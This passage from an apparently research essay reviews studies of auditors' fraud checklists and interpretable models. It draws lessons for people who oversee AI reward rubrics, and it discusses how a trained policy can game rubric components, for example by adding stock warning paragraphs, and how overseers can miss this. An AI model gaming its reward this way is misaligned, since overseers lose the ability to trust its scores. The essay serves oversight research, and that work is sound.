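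The experiments don't test whether people trust misleading names, because the names were accurate and the model did use the number of bathrooms. They also provide little evidence that a visible formula raises confidence. In the first experiment, people were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, in the visible two-part model than in the hidden eight-part one, but the second experiment found no significant difference.

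The researchers used the formula to design the misleading apartments. Anyone looking for a weakness in it could see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Participants had the same formula but were busy estimating prices. An overseer might similarly get more from a rubric by looking for loopholes in it before training than by using its scores to judge individual responses.

### Checklists for spotting fraud

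Financial auditors have used readable breakdowns for decades. Before checking a company's accounts, they often fill in a checklist of warning signs, called red flags, and then rate the risk of fraud. The checklist is supposed to stop them from overlooking anything.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a real fraud that led to action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Auditors who used a standard checklist rated the risk lower than those who worked without one. Auditors who received a standard audit plan designed less effective procedures for catching the fraud than those who did not.

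Giving a fraudulent company a lower rating is a mistake, but one case isn't enough to tell whether the checklist lowers ratings for all companies or only for fraudulent ones. If it lowers them for all companies, auditors will catch fewer frauds but also raise fewer false alarms, and an audit firm could compensate by lowering the rating at which it investigates. Lowering ratings only for fraudulent companies would be much worse, because it would make them harder to tell apart from honest ones.

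Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, describes a 1989 experiment by Pincus in which a red-flag questionnaire lowered auditors' ratings of fraud risk in a case with fraud but made no significant difference in a case without it. Pincus suggested that auditors without the questionnaire may have concentrated on bad signs, while those with it considered a more balanced set of good, neutral and bad ones.

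Wood proposed another explanation and tested it on 140 senior auditors from four large firms. An auditor with a list of red flags may compare every fact about the company with the list and treat anything that doesn't match as a sign of honesty. Wood therefore added irrelevant facts to some case files, such as the company having cancelled one of its 11 holidays. The checklist had 19 warning signs, each marked yes or no. Auditors then rated the risk of fraud from 0 to 9:

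| Company | Checklist, relevant facts only | Checklist, irrelevant facts added | No checklist, relevant facts only | No checklist, irrelevant facts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 7.00 | 6.50 | 6.07 | 6.60 |
| Low risk | 5.58 | 4.82 | 5.61 | 5.37 |
| Difference | 1.42 | 1.68 | 0.46 | 1.23 |

Irrelevant facts led auditors with the checklist to give ratings 0.63 points lower on average, and auditors without it to give ratings 0.15 points higher. Wood concludes that the checklist impaired judgment.

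The last row of the table suggests otherwise. Auditors with the checklist separated the risky company from the safer one by a wider margin than auditors without it, whether or not the file contained irrelevant facts. When the file included irrelevant facts, as a real audit file would, both groups gave the risky company nearly the same rating. The checklist appears harmful largely because its users rated that company higher to begin with, at 7.00, when they saw only relevant facts. Neither reading is secure, because the wider margin isn't statistically significant by a rough calculation, and Wood's main result ($p=0.04$) wouldn't be either under a two-sided test.

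The evidence that checklists hide fraud is mixed. Asare and Wright's result is a reason for concern, but Wood's data don't show that a checklist makes a risky company look safe.

### Splitting one judgment into several

Another set of experiments asked auditors to judge parts of fraud risk separately before giving an overall rating. Wilks and Zimbelman (2004), in *Decomposition of Fraud-Risk Assessments and Auditors' Sensitivity to Fraud Cues*, tested this on 52 audit managers. The parts were management's attitude, its incentive to commit fraud and its opportunity to do so. The study addressed the concern that auditors who meet an executive who seems honest pay too little attention to incentive and opportunity.

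When management's attitude looked good, audit managers who rated the parts separately were more reassured by signs of low risk in incentive and opportunity, but they were no more alert to signs of high risk.

Wilks and Zimbelman offered an explanation in a BYU press release, *Accounting policy proposals won't help catch future Enrons*. They said that rating the parts separately draws attention to a large bonus or weak controls, but also to the executive's good character, which then seems even better, so the two effects cancel out. An overseer reading a reward breakdown may likewise see a falling accuracy score next to an excellent safety score and feel less alarmed than the accuracy score warrants.

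In *The Influence of Judgment Decomposition on Auditors' Fraud Risk Assessments*, Simon, Smith and Zimbelman (2018) found a clearer drop in concern when auditors split risks differently. Among 101 experienced auditors, those who separately rated how likely a problem was and how large it would be, as auditing standards recommend, were less concerned about high-risk fraud schemes than those who gave a single rating. Two experiments with students produced the same result for serious risks. Separate ratings also made the auditors' judgments more coherent and reduced the influence of emotional reactions when risks were high, so some of the lost concern may have been overreaction.

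Other studies found benefits from rating the parts separately. *Effects of Decomposition and Categorization on Fraud-Risk Assessments* compared auditors who did this with auditors who only sorted the warning signs into categories. It found that when management's attitude looked good, auditors who rated the parts responded more to changes in incentive and opportunity. They also saw more need to revise the audit plan and extend the testing. *Different Approaches to Fraud Risk Assessment and Their Implications on Audit Planning* likewise found that rating the parts helped auditors distinguish high from low risk better than the traditional method did.

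The choice of parts can also affect people's judgments. In *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors' fraud risk judgments*, 89 auditors used either a form that divided fraud risk into the usual three parts or one that added a fourth, the person's capability to carry out the fraud. Those who used the four-part form rated the risk significantly higher. An overseer's concern might similarly depend on which components a developer displays.

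*Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism* describes an experiment in which auditors predisposed towards a low rating of fraud risk were less sceptical during the audit than auditors who knew nothing about the risk. Among senior auditors, a high rating made no difference compared with having no information. A reassuring score may therefore change people's behaviour more than an alarming one. But the experiment tested the effect of the rating itself, so a single reassuring total could have the same effect as a breakdown.

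### How an audit differs from reward oversight

Fraud auditors and reward overseers both look for an uncommon problem in records that mostly look normal, and a list of criteria can shape what they look for. A manager who knows the checklist can arrange the accounts to pass it, much as a policy can learn to satisfy a rubric.

False assurance is more likely with rewards than with the auditors' checklists. The auditors filled in the checklists themselves, so they had to look at the evidence for each item. An overseer usually receives marks that a judge has already assigned, and can accept "explains the risk: yes" without opening the response. The auditors' lists also contained only indirect signs of fraud, such as heavy debt, which nobody would mistake for a direct measurement of honesty, whereas an overseer can easily mistake a component called "accuracy" for a direct measurement of accuracy.

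Other differences make the audit results less relevant. Auditors without a checklist still had the whole case file, whereas an overseer who sees only the total lacks any information the components might have provided. The auditors also rated one company at a single point in time. An overseer can follow the same components over hundreds of training steps and might notice a change even if the scores were misleading at every step. Most of these studies also measured how worried auditors were, not whether they found a particular fault.

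### Ways to make people check

One remedy is to have people form their own view before they see any scores. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, participants priced all 12 apartments before learning that there was a model, and the harm from showing the formula disappeared. That experiment also dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, but so did the fourth, and the harm came back. The early estimates are therefore the more likely explanation, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to make them.

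For a rubric, this would mean reading a sample of responses and grading them on the most important criteria before looking at the judge's marks. If the overseer rejects three out of ten responses on accuracy and the judge passes all ten, the disagreement is obvious. Reading the judge's marks first could lead the overseer to accept some of the same mistakes.

A warning about unusual cases also worked, but the researchers wrote it knowing exactly what was wrong. An automatic warning system would have to detect what was unusual on its own. Simple measurements could catch some cases, such as responses that are three times longer than before training or that share a new closing phrase. Even then, a warning may not fully fix the problem. For the smaller apartment, the 0.16 difference that remained after the warning wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a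 difference of 0.3.

A more demanding approach is to make people look for evidence that the reassuring explanation is wrong. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* tested a version of this by prompting some auditors to connect the red flags and odd financial results to what the company's managers wanted to achieve. These auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks. In the StarCraft experiment, the review procedure that helped people find faults also relied partly on set questions.

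An overseer could adapt the auditors' prompt by writing down the easiest way for a policy to raise each component, then searching the latest responses for it. For "explains the risks of the drug", the easiest way might be to add a stock paragraph of warnings. If the same paragraph appears in answers about unrelated drugs, the rising score probably doesn't reflect better explanations. Ehsan and colleagues mention a broader family of such methods, cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgments and make people reason more carefully, but they didn't design their experiment to test one.

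A display could also show two judges' marks next to each other. An overseer who sees "accuracy: 90%" from one judge and "accuracy: 55%" from another can't assume that both measured accuracy. None of the experiments above tested a display like this, and it could create a lot of work. The two judges in *Rubric Dropout* disagreed so often that an overseer could check only a random sample of the disagreements.

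The display would also give false assurance to the overseer, who would trust the marks that both judges agree on. Judges can make the same mistakes, so the sample that a person reads should include responses that both judges passed.
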